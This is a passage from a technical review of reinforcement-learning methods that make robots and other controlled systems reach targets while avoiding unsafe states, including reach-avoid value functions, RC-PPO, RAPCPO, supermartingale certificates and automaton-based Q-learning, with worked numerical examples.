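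A safety constraint can also force arrival without a deadline if the agent can stay safe only at the target. A drone with a limited battery, for example, has to land before the battery runs out. If a crash counts as a violation and a landed drone counts as safe, a policy can satisfy the constraint only by reaching a landing place. The constraint doesn't determine which one, so a drone that must land at a particular depot still needs a separate requirement.

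These methods constrain the right thing when a task's only hard requirement is to stay safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the discounted safety value to a car that has to avoid a crash, and a car that stops safely has done what the emergency required. The methods also suit the quadrotor with altitude limits if following the circle is only a preference, because the quadrotor loses only some reward when it leaves the circle to stay within the limits.

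## How can a policy be trained on reaching itself?

Reaching a target depends on the best moment of a rollout, so some methods score each rollout by that moment alone. The designer supplies a function g(s) that is zero or less inside the target and positive outside it, usually based on the distance to the target. The reach value of a rollout is the smallest g along the way:

V = min_t g(s_t).

It is zero or less exactly when the rollout reaches the target. If the rollout fails, the reach value shows how close it came.

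In the ten-decision example, g can be the number of advances still needed, so a rollout with seven advances scores 3. At θ = 0.5, the average score is 5. Raising θ lowers this average at a rate of 10 but raises the probability of arrival at a rate of only 0.02. A batch with no arrivals is therefore enough to determine that θ should increase.

The reach value also corrects the ranking error caused by using a total distance cost. A robot that goes straight to its target scores 0, and so does one that waits for 20 steps first. A robot that stops in the neighbouring cell scores 1 and fails, although its total distance cost was lower than that of the robot that waited.

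### Reaching the target safely

To include safety, the designer adds the function h from the previous section, which is positive in unsafe states. If the rollout stopped at step T, its score would be the larger of g at that step and the worst h so far. The reach-avoid value takes the best possible stopping step:

V = min_T max{g(s_T), max_{t≤T} h(s_t)}.

This is zero or less only if the robot is in the target at some step T and has been safe up to then. Anything that happens after T is irrelevant.

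The corresponding Bellman equation is

V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), V(s′)}},

where s′ is the next state. The minimum chooses between stopping now and carrying on. The maximum then ensures that no later success can cancel a violation in the current state.

Suppose that a robot moves along four cells from left to right. Cell 4 is the target and cell 2 is unsafe:

| Cell | g | h | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
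| 4 | −1 | −2 | max{−2, −1} | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | max{−2, min{1, −1}} | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | max{1, min{2, −1}} | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | max{−2, min{3, 1}} | 1 |

The calculation starts at the target and works backwards. The robot can succeed from cell 3 but not from cell 1, because it would have to cross cell 2. If cell 2 were safe, with h = −2, all four cells, including the target, would have a value of −1, because this equation does not reward arriving early.

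### Why the equation needs a discount

Like the equation for the safety value, this one can have many solutions. If the robot breaks down in cell 1, the equation becomes V = max{−2, min{3, V}}, which holds for every number from −2 to 3. The correct value is 3, but a negative solution would wrongly indicate that the broken robot can reach the target. The equation is not a contraction, because applying it to two different estimates need not bring them closer together.

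Hsu and colleagues turn it into one by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{g(s), h(s)} + γ max{h(s), min{g(s), V(s′)}}.

Hsu and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends immediately. If it does, the robot's score depends only on where it is. For the broken robot, the only solution is now 3. As with the safety value, the discount makes repeated updates converge to a single answer. They use this to prove that Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, converges in finite problems.

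The discount changes the values, however. If all four cells are safe, they become:

| Cell | No discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.17 | 0.54 |

At γ = 0.8, cell 1 appears to be a failure even though the robot can reach the target from there. However, a cell never appears to be a success if the robot cannot reach the target from it. Outside the target, the first term of the equation is positive, so V can be zero or less only if the current state is safe and the next state's value is negative. That next value must be further below zero than the current one, by a factor of at least 1/γ. Since the values have a lower limit, they cannot keep falling this way forever, so a route with negative values must eventually enter the target.

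Discounting the reach-avoid value only hides some of the states from which the robot can succeed. This is less dangerous than discounting the safety value, which made a car look safe when it was certain to cross the line. Hsu and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a state from the set of predicted successes, and that under mild conditions this set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. But they found that starting with γ as high as 0.99 could make learning extremely slow, so in some experiments they started at 0.8 and raised it in stages.

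### The particle experiment

Hsu and colleagues tested their equation on a particle that moves upwards at a constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. It has to reach a target box without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving the area. They compared reach-avoid learning with ordinary reinforcement learning, which minimised a cost of −1 for reaching the target plus a penalty for failure. Each of the 50 runs had 400,000 updates.

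Ordinary learning was much slower than reach-avoid learning with a penalty of 0.1, and did reasonably well with a penalty of 1, though its final success rate was lower than that of reach-avoid learning. Hsu and colleagues then put two thin obstacles in the particle's way. Ordinary learning failed when the particle started in the region below them, even when training episodes ended at each collision. Reach-avoid learning succeeded from nearly every starting point where success was possible.

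The comparison was unequal in two ways. The reach-avoid method learned from distances to the target and the obstacles, while the ordinary method received a signal only when it reached the target or hit an obstacle. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the reward for reaching the target did not spread easily to the region below the obstacles. They also used a γ of 0.95 for the ordinary method and 0.9999 for their own. At 0.95, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.6 per cent of its full value. The experiment shows that the whole method works well, but not how much of the improvement comes from the equation.

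The value is guaranteed to be cautious only when it is solved exactly, and a neural network approximates it. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the network predicted success but the learned policy failed. The rate of these false successes was 6.6 or 7.9 per cent for a simulated car, depending on how sharply it could turn, and 20 per cent for a lunar lander. They recommend simulating the policy from the current state instead of trusting the predicted value. With a perfect simulator, this eliminates false successes, although the policy may still fail from states where a better one would succeed.

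### Adding a cost: RC-PPO

A reach-avoid value shows whether a robot can arrive, but not how much energy it needs. RC-PPO, the method whose low energy use stood out in the control benchmarks, includes the cost by adding two numbers to the state. So and colleagues define them as follows:

- y is −1 as long as the rollout has been safe, and changes permanently to +1 once it enters the unsafe set.
- z is the remaining budget. It starts at a chosen value z₀ and falls by the cost of each step.

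They then replace g with

ĝ = max{g, Cy, −z},

where C is a positive constant, in practice the largest value of g. The result is zero or less only if the robot is in the target, has never been unsafe and has not overspent. A single reach value, min_t ĝ, therefore covers all three requirements. Because y records any earlier violation, the Bellman equation no longer needs h and becomes V = min{ĝ, V′}.

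The problem of finding the lowest-cost safe route to the target has now become one of finding the smallest starting budget z₀ with which the robot can achieve a reach value of zero or less. RC-PPO solves this in two phases.

In the first phase, it trains one policy for many budgets. Each rollout starts with a random z₀ from a range set by the designer, and the policy's actions can depend on the remaining budget. Training uses a version of PPO with a discounted reach equation similar to Hsu and colleagues'. On Pendulum, the trained policy saved energy when the budget was small but failed to get the pendulum upright. When the budget was large, it succeeded quickly, but its cost was high.

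Only the steps before a rollout's best moment can affect its score. An exact policy gradient would therefore leave out the rest. So and colleagues found this hard to simulate and used the ordinary distribution of states instead. They prove that a simplified version of the first phase converges, but only to a locally optimal policy, which might never reach the target.

The second phase makes the policy deterministic by always taking its most probable action, and retrains the value function to match. RC-PPO then searches for the smallest budget by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Suppose that a robot has a fast route to the target that costs 9 units and a slow one that costs 5, and that the search starts with a range from 0 to 16:

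| Budget tried | Can the robot reach the target? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes, by the slow route | 0–8 |
| 4 | No | 4–8 |
| 6 | Yes, by the slow route | 4–6 |
| 5 | Yes, by the slow route | 4–5 |
| 4.5 | No | 4.5–5 |

The range narrows towards 5, and a budget of 5 allows only the slow route. The designer never has to decide how many units of energy reaching the target is worth.

### A separate budget for every start

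The search uses the value at one particular state, so each start gets its own budget. In the earlier example with two starts, RC-PPO would find a budget of 10 for A and 30 for B. A single CMDP limit cannot do this, because it applies to the average over both starts. RC-PPO's budget applies to each rollout separately, so a low cost on one rollout cannot offset a high cost on another.

The designer still has to choose a range of budgets that includes the right one for every starting state. RC-PPO must also repeat the search whenever it needs the budget for a new state. To avoid this delay, it can train another network on examples solved in advance to predict the budget.

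Discounting makes the budgets slightly too large. Suppose each move along the safe four-cell chain uses 1 unit of budget, so the trip from cell 1 needs 3. If the robot arrives with w units left, ĝ at the target is −w for small w. At γ = 0.9, the discounted value at cell 1 is 0.561 − 0.729w, which is zero or less only if w is at least 0.77, so the search would return 3.77 instead of 3. At γ = 0.99 it would return about 3.06, though the error can be larger on longer routes.

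So and colleagues prove that the discounted value has the right sign if γ is close enough to 1 and ĝ drops from positive to well below zero on arrival. They try to create this drop by setting g to −300 everywhere in the target. But ĝ is the largest of its three terms, so it is still −1 for a robot that arrives with one unit of budget left. Their adjustment therefore doesn't remove the error when the robot has almost used up its budget, which is always the case when it starts with close to the smallest possible budget.

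### Random environments and unsafe failures

RC-PPO's theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Oswin So and colleagues note that this rules out domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for a real robot by varying the simulator's physics during training.

When outcomes are random, a few very good scores can offset many failures in the average reach value, just as low-cost rollouts can offset high-cost ones in a CMDP. Suppose that, in a version of the ten-decision example, a robot always tries to advance but slips and stays in place one time in ten. Let g be −300 in the target and 100 times the number of missing advances elsewhere, which resembles the scaling in So and colleagues' experiments. The robot misses one advance on average, which contributes 100 to its average score. It reaches the target in 35 per cent of rollouts, which contributes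 −105. With an ample budget, its average reach value is about −5. RC-PPO would treat this negative value as success, although the robot fails in nearly two thirds of rollouts.

So and colleagues also point out that two failing policies can have the same value even if only one of them is unsafe. For example, suppose two robots get as far as cell 3 of the chain, where g is 1. One stops there, and the other turns round and drives into a hazard. Both score 1 because the value depends only on the best moment. If a robot cannot reach its target, RC-PPO may therefore not train it to stay safe. RCRL, by contrast, reduces the worst violation even where it cannot prevent one.

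### Keeping the sign exact

Later researchers found a way to discount the reach-avoid value without misclassifying any states. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, multiply g and h by a factor that shrinks over time. In discrete steps, their value is

V = min_T max{γ^T g(s_T), max_{t≤T} γ^t h(s_t)}.

Multiplying a number by a positive factor does not change its sign, so the robot can succeed from exactly the states with negative values, whatever the discount. On the safe four-cell chain, cell 1 has a value of −0.51 at γ = 0.8, whereas Hsu and colleagues' equation gave it 0.54. Li and colleagues prove that their equation is also a contraction. Their version is in continuous time and guarantees success even against the worst possible disturbance, such as a wind that always blows in the least helpful direction.

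The exact sign has a drawback for learning. If one robot breaks down three cells from the target and another breaks down one cell away, both discounted distances shrink towards zero over time. With no time limit, both robots have a value of 0, so the value doesn't show which came closer. Hsu and colleagues' equation gives them values of 3 and 1. It may therefore be more useful early in training, when most rollouts fail, even though it is less accurate about which states can succeed. Li and colleagues did not face this problem because they computed their values by solving a differential equation for a simulated car, without reinforcement learning.

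A vehicle can meet a reach-avoid requirement by touching the loading dock and rolling away again. Under the stricter stabilise-avoid requirement, it must settle in part of the target and stay safe forever. Li and colleagues solve this stricter problem in two steps, combining their reach-avoid value with a second function that shows where a controller can hold the system and how quickly it settles there.

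In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) apply the same type of discount to problems where the policy must reach a target but has nothing to avoid. They say earlier work achieved either a contraction or the exact sign, although Li and colleagues prove both for the harder reach-avoid problem. El-Hajj and colleagues add a step-by-step version of the equation that reinforcement learning can approximate from samples. In their experiments, the results agreed closely with conventional numerical solutions.

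### Tasks with more than one part

*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (ICLR 2026) extends this approach to tasks with two objectives, such as visiting two targets. Solving for each objective separately can give the wrong answer. For example, if a drone has enough charge to reach either of two towers but not both, each reach value would be negative even though the drone cannot complete the task.

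The solution is to include the second part in the definition of success for the first. Write g₁ and g₂ for the distances to the two towers, and V₁ and V₂ for the corresponding reach values. At any moment, max{g₁, V₂} is zero or less if the drone is at the first tower and can still get to the second. The task is then an ordinary reach problem with the target function

min{max{g₁, V₂}, max{g₂, V₁}},

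which allows either order. The drone's state must include its charge, so that V₂ takes account of the energy it has already used. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends this kind of decomposition to problems with an opponent and applies it to drug dosing.

Control theorists study several standard tasks, such as reaching a target by a deadline, avoiding obstacles until a deadline or being in a particular place at the deadline. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that five of them are special cases of one general task. In that task, the system must either reach a target by the deadline or be in a certain final region at the deadline, and it must respect its constraints until it does either.

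One of their examples shows why the two options need to be solved together. A boat is 2 kilometres west of a buoy. Its engine can move it east at up to 1 kilometre per hour, and an unpredictable current can push it either way at the same speed. The boat succeeds if it comes within 1 kilometre of the buoy during the next four hours, or if it ends that time anywhere west of the buoy or less than 1 kilometre east of it. A steady westward current can prevent the first outcome, and a steady eastward current can prevent the second. But the boat always achieves one of them, because it can't end up too far east without passing the buoy.

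Hirsch and colleagues also use the final region to join tasks. They define the final region of an earlier task using the value function of a later one, much as V₂ was part of the first target in the drone example. Another of their examples requires a system either to reach a target safely or to stay safe throughout. An objective like this would address RC-PPO's problem with unsafe failures, since a robot that couldn't reach its target could still meet the objective by avoiding hazards. This work concerns the value functions themselves, and a learned policy would still have to approximate them.

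### What the distance function contributes

All these methods need a function g that is negative in the target and positive elsewhere. In theory, almost any such function will work. For example, if g is 1 everywhere outside the target and −1 inside it, the reach value has the correct sign. But every failed rollout then scores 1, so a batch without arrivals is as uninformative as it was for CPO. Pan and colleagues' comparison of two learning signals also suggests this.

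Much of these methods' ability to learn to reach a target therefore comes from using the distance to the target, which other methods could also use. RC-PPO's main advantage over methods with a distance-based reward was its lower cost, which is better evidence for how it handles budgets than for the reach value.

The designer must also choose carefully how to measure distance to the target. In Safety Hopper, So and colleagues weighted an error in height ten times as heavily as an equal error in horizontal position. For Safety HalfCheetah, their paper gives a formula that measures distance to the hopper's target instead of the cheetah's. This is probably a misprint, because RC-PPO learned to reach the right target. The printed formula would have guided a policy to a point in front of the obstacle, well short of the goal.

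Even a correct distance can be unhelpful. In the earlier example, the robot is one cell from its target but has to make a fifteen-move detour around a wall. Its best distance stays at 1 until the last move, so the reach value neither penalises nor encourages the detour. Using the length of the route around the wall as g would solve this, but the designer would have to know the route. Some tasks have no useful distance. A combination lock, for instance, doesn't show how many digits are correct.

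CPO could also use a good measure of distance to the target, where one exists. SCPO's method for turning the largest cost into a sum also works for the smallest distance. The state would include the smallest distance so far, and each time the policy reduced it, the policy would receive a negative cost equal in size to the reduction. The undiscounted sum of these costs equals the reach value minus the starting distance.

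In the ten-decision example, each advance would then have a cost of −1. If the designer requires the average number of missing advances to be at most 0.1, at most one rollout in ten can fail, because every failed rollout misses at least one advance. CPO would have to raise θ to 0.99 to satisfy the constraint, which gives a 90.4 per cent probability of arrival. It could measure its progress from the first batch, because every advance would count. With a continuous distance, the designer would need to add a minimum penalty for every miss, since otherwise a policy could satisfy the limit by always stopping just outside the target.

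## Can the probability of arrival be constrained or proved?

Wind, slipping wheels and noisy motors can throw a robot off course, so a designer can often require only that it arrive with at least a given probability. A training method can estimate this probability and use the estimate to guide the policy. This doesn't require the system's equations, but it doesn't prove that the policy meets the requirement. With a known model, a designer can prove that the probability is at least, say, 90 per cent, though researchers have so far done this only for small systems.

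### Estimating the chance of arrival in each state

RC-PPO has trouble with randomness because a few very good scores can offset many failures in an average. RAPCPO, the method of Pan and colleagues, avoids this by giving every state in the target the same score. Its function g equals −M in the target, where M is a positive constant, and is positive everywhere else. Its function h equals M in the unsafe set and −M elsewhere. The value of a state is the solution of

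V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γE[V(s′)]}},

where the expectation covers both the policy's choice of action and the randomness of the environment. Pan and colleagues call the right-hand side a clamped Bellman operator, because g limits the discounted average from above and h limits it from below. They prove that it is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single solution.

In the target, V is −M. In the unsafe set it is M, as long as g never exceeds M. A robot that stays safe but never arrives has a value of 0. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever V is negative,

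P(safe arrival) ≥ −V/M.

Suppose a robot's next move takes it into the target with probability 0.9, and γ is 0.999. If the robot otherwise gets stuck in a safe place, V is −0.9γM and the theorem guarantees a probability of about 0.90, which is almost exact. If it otherwise enters the unsafe set, V is γ(−0.9M + 0.1M), and the guarantee drops to about 0.80. The true probability of arrival is the same in both cases, but the guarantee is lower in the second because entering the unsafe set contributes +M, which offsets the −M from an arrival.

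### Correcting for long journeys

Discounting weakens the bound on long tasks. If a robot always arrives after T steps, V is −γ^T M, so the theorem guarantees an arrival probability of only γ^T. At γ = 0.999, this is 0.90 for 100 steps, 0.50 for 700 and 0.14 for 2,000. Pan and colleagues note that adjusting γ alone cannot remove this effect.

They therefore divide the bound by a correction factor,

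φ = E[γ^T | success],

which is the average discount over the rollouts that arrive safely. For the robot that always takes 700 steps, φ is also 0.50, and the corrected estimate is 1. A separate neural network learns φ from successful rollouts. If a rollout arrives at step T, the network's training target for the state at step t is γ^(T−t). Failed rollouts don't update this network, so it learns nothing until the policy first succeeds.

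Pan and colleagues state that the corrected estimate is not a certified bound on the probability. It would still be one if V and φ were exact, because the average of γ^T, counting failures as zero, equals φ times the probability of success, and −V/M cannot exceed this average since failures contribute zero or less. But RAPCPO has to learn both V and φ. If the true φ is 0.8 and the network predicts 0.4, the estimated probability doubles. The uncorrected figure also depends on a learned V, so it doesn't prove a bound for a trained policy either.

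On FrozenLake, a small grid world, the correction brought estimates from a simpler equation much closer to the true probabilities. On the control tasks, policies trained without it had higher costs. This makes sense because an estimate that is too low excludes states in which RAPCPO should be reducing cost.

### Using the threshold in training

In states where the estimated probability of arrival is below the threshold p, RAPCPO updates the policy only to increase the chance of arrival. In other states it also updates the policy to reduce cost, and if the two updates conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. The estimates change throughout training, and RAPCPO does not enforce the threshold in every round. Pan and colleagues prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy for the approximate problem that uses these estimates.

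With p = 0.5, the trained policies reached their targets far more often than required. Pan and colleagues attribute this to how RAPCPO combines the updates, which lets it keep improving the probability of arrival after a state has passed the threshold. The penalty for unsafe failures may also contribute. In the one-move example, if every failure is unsafe, the corrected estimate reaches 0.5 only when the robot succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time.

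The penalty for failure cannot compensate for a threshold of 0. A robot standing still in a safe place has V = 0, which already satisfies that threshold, so optimisation can favour reducing cost over reaching the target. This explains why the robot in Safety Hopper hardly moved when Pan and colleagues set the threshold p to 0.

In their comparison of learning signals, the version with the sparser signal used a plain equation, which sets the value to 1 in the target, 0 in the unsafe set and γE[v(s′)] elsewhere. Both versions used the correction factor. Pan and colleagues credit the clamped equation's much higher reach rates to the way g varies outside the target. In the exact solution, however, two robots stuck at different distances from the target both have a value of 0. The distance can help while the estimates are still inaccurate, or in states that lead to danger, where g caps the value.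 Unlike the plain equation, the clamped equation also separates unsafe failures from harmless ones. The experiment introduced this separation and the variation in g together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A function that falls until arrival

To prove that a policy arrives, one can look for a function of the state that tends to fall as the system runs and cannot fall forever. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, call their version a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. For a probability threshold p below 1, the function V must meet four conditions:

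- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

If such a function exists, the policy reaches the target safely with probability at least p from every start state. This V is unrelated to RAPCPO's value. Low values of V are good because they are far from the level V has in unsafe states.

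As an example, take a robot on a line of cells with its target at cell 0 and danger from cell 5 onwards. It starts at cell 2. Each move takes it one cell closer to the target with probability 0.8 and one cell further away with probability 0.2. A suitable function triples with each cell:

| Cell | V | Expected V after one move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 0.11 | not needed |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 (start) | 1 | 0.87 |
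| 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 5 (unsafe) | 27 | 23.4 |

V is 27 at the edge of the unsafe set, so 1/(1 − p) can be as high as 27, which gives p = 0.963. The average of V starts at 1 and never rises, so at most one rollout in 27 can reach V = 27, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. The remaining rollouts must reach the target. If they stayed between the target and the unsafe set forever, V would keep falling by at least ε on average and would become negative, which it cannot be. The exact probability in this example is 98.5 per cent, about two percentage points above the proved bound.

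This is a probabilistic version of the well-foundedness argument that Alpern and Schneider described for liveness. It works without a deadline, unlike a test with simulated rollouts. If there is an unsafe set, it cannot prove a probability of exactly 1, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) obtain a tighter bound from the same kind of function by measuring its expected decrease as a factor instead of a fixed amount. In the example, each move multiplies V by 0.867 on average. The robot needs at least three moves to get from cell 2 to the danger, so the average V is at most 0.867³, or 0.65, by then. At most 0.65/27 of rollouts can therefore become unsafe, which raises the guaranteed probability from 96.3 to 97.6 per cent.

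### Finding the function

Nobody knows a suitable function for a real controller in advance. The 2022 method trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for V, and a verifier then checks the conditions. The verifier adds any state where a condition fails to the training data, and training resumes. The loop ends when V passes the check or time runs out.

The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid and demands a larger decrease at each one:

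E[V(next state)] < V(state) − τK.

Here τ is the grid spacing, and K limits how quickly the condition can change between grid points. K equals L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1), where L_V, L_f and L_π limit how quickly V, the system's dynamics and the policy can change. If all three constants are 2, K is 14, and with a spacing of 0.01 the average of V has to fall by more than 0.14 at every step. A spacing of 0.001 reduces the required fall to 0.014, but needs 100 times as many grid points in two dimensions and a million times as many in six.

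Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a time limit of three hours. They compared it with an earlier kind of certificate, which proves only arrival, by working out afterwards what it implied about safety. The highest probabilities that each approach could prove were:

| Task | Arrival and safety together | Arrival first, safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
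| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering past two obstacles | 90.4% | no proof |

These probabilities are proved minimums, so the policies may succeed more often. The method needs the system's equations, a limit on how quickly their values can change, the distribution of the noise and a bounded state space. The proof applies only to the model, so a real robot that differs from it has no guarantee.

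The method also needs a fairly good initial policy. Žikelić and colleagues first trained each policy for 100 rounds of PPO, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. When they stopped after only 20 rounds, the verifier could not prove the required probability for any of the three policies without further training. Training the policy and V together made the proof succeed for two of them, but not for the pendulum policy.

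An expected cost can encode the probability of arrival, so methods such as CPO can constrain that probability even though, as Žikelić and colleagues object, their constraints hold only in expectation. The more important advantage of Žikelić and colleagues' method is that it proves a minimum for the probability from every start state, while CPO estimates an average from samples.

### Training against a verifier

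If the system has no noise, a verifier can try to show that every rollout arrives. Wang and Zhu also use the verifier's result as a training signal. In their main example, an oscillator has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a control input u:

ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u.

The oscillator starts near (−0.5, 0.5) and must be within 0.05 of zero in both variables after 120 control steps, or six seconds. On the way it must avoid the rectangle where x₁ is between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.35. The controller is a short program with one condition and two linear formulas. One formula first pushes the oscillator away from the obstacle, and the other then brings it to the target.

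The controller reached the target in extensive simulations, but the verifier could not confirm that it always would. For each time step, the verifier computes a region that contains every state the oscillator could be in. These regions are slightly too large, and the errors accumulate until the last region extends beyond the target, even if every real rollout ends inside it.

Wang and Zhu turn this overlap into a loss by measuring how far the last region extends beyond the target and how far any region extends into forbidden states, then taking the larger distance. If the last region reaches x₁ = 0.07, for instance, it is 0.02 beyond the target's edge. A loss of zero proves that every rollout from the start region is safe and ends in the target. To reduce the loss, the method creates two versions of the controller, one with small random changes added to its parameters and one with the same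 changes subtracted. It runs the verifier on both and moves the parameters towards the version with the lower loss, so it doesn't need the verifier's derivatives.

This loss measures how far the worst case is from success, so the controller can learn from it even if none of its rollouts reaches the target. The loss also includes the verifier's errors, so if two controllers perform equally well in simulation, training can favour the one that is easier to verify.

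For the oscillator, the whole process took about 26 seconds. Two verifiers for neural networks each needed more than 100 seconds for a single pass on a simple controller for the same system, which is why Wang and Zhu chose short programs. They also proved that any rollout starting in the target returns to it safely within another 120 steps. Applying this result repeatedly shows that the oscillator keeps returning forever.

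The method requires exact differential equations without noise, and the loss can get stuck above zero because no verifier can settle every case. The benchmarks are also small. The oscillator has two state variables, a cart with a swinging arm has four, and none of the specifications refers to a variable beyond the fifth. RAPCPO proves much less but needs only a simulator, so Pan and colleagues could use it on a simulated aircraft and on running and hopping robots.

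### Why arrival is harder to enforce than safety

Even with a known model, safety and arrival need different treatment during training. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) divide the states into regions and the possible controllers into groups, then compute where each group could take the system from each region. If a group could lead into an obstacle, they rule it out for that region. During training, they adjust the network's weights so that the network always belongs to a permitted group. This guarantees that the trained controller is safe, however badly training goes.

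Sun and Shoukry state that they cannot enforce arrival in this way, although their goal has a deadline. They use the model to pick groups of controllers that might reach the goal, train a network within each group, and verify the result. If verification fails, they retrain some of the networks or try other groups. One reason for the difference is that a designer can rule out unsafe moves one region at a time, while arrival depends on the whole sequence of moves.

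### Several targets in order

Many tasks involve more than one target. A warehouse robot may have to collect a parcel before going to the dock, and may be barred from an area until it has the parcel. The robot's position doesn't show which stage it has reached, so the policy needs some memory. The simplest example is Chow and colleagues' extra bit, which records whether a rollout has entered a hazard. An automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them, extends this idea to longer tasks. Software can build one from a requirement written in linear temporal logic.

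Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, add the current stage to the state and use it to look up the current target and safety condition. One of their tasks is to avoid an obstacle until the robot reaches target 1, and then go to target 2:

| Stage | Current target | Area to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Target 1 | Obstacle |
| After target 1 | Target 2 | None |
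| Finished | Stay at target 2 | None |

If the robot enters the obstacle during the first stage, the automaton moves to a failed stage with no way out.

The method, ACQL, learns two values for each action. One predicts the reward, which the robot earns only near the final target after completing the earlier stages. The other predicts the smallest safety margin on the rest of the rollout, where a negative margin means a violation. The policy chooses the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted margin is above zero. ACQL therefore constrains safety but not arrival, which it encourages only through the reward. In a random environment, even the safety constraint applies only to an average over rollouts.

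Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two other methods that use automata. The Logical Options Framework trains a separate policy for each target and penalises violations. CRM-RS gives extra reward for progress through the stages and ends a rollout when it becomes unsafe. The success rates on two of the five tasks were:

| Robot and task | ACQL | Logical Options | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
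| Point mass, two targets in order | 83.8% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Quadcopter, two targets in order | 100% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, two targets in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Point mass, obstacle until target 1 | 60.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Quadcopter, obstacle until target 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, obstacle until target 1 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

ACQL's advantage was largest when the task included an obstacle. Without one, the Logical Options Framework did about as well. ACQL was also unreliable on one task with the point mass. Its success rate averaged 60 per cent over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which would result if three runs always succeeded and two never did. In all 16 simulated rollouts of another task, an ACQL policy moved a robot arm to three targets in order without hitting the walls or table. Manganaris and colleagues then ran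 the policy successfully on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

Hindsight replay accounted for much of ACQL's success. Without relabelled rollouts, ACQL's average success rate fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent across all tasks except one that repeats forever. ACQL can use these rollouts because Q-learning can learn from data that other policies produced. The automaton provides an intermediate target at each stage, but the robot still needs a way to learn from failed attempts to reach it.

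The form of the safety constraint also mattered. When Manganaris and colleagues constrained a discounted sum of violations instead of the smallest margin, the success rate on tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits. They argue that predicting whether a rollout will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting the sum.

ACQL considers only the targets of the current stage, so it may reach one target in a way that makes the next harder to reach. It also doesn't prove that the robot will complete the task. Žikelić and colleagues (2023) combine ordered targets with certificates by splitting a task into stages and training a policy and a reach-avoid supermartingale for each one. The certificate for a stage must hold from every state in which the previous stage could end. They tested this method, which still needs a known model, on a simulated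 nine-room building with random disturbances.

The probabilities of the stages multiply, so a task with many stages needs a very reliable policy for each one. If each of three stages has a guaranteed success probability of 90 per cent, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 73 per cent. To guarantee 90 per cent overall, each of the three stages needs about 96.5 per cent, and each of ten stages would need about 99 per cent. With requirements this high, a proof can fail with the original bound but succeed with the tighter one. In the example with the line of cells, the original bound of 96.3 per cent would just miss the requirement for three stages, while the tighter bound of 97.6 per cent would meet it.
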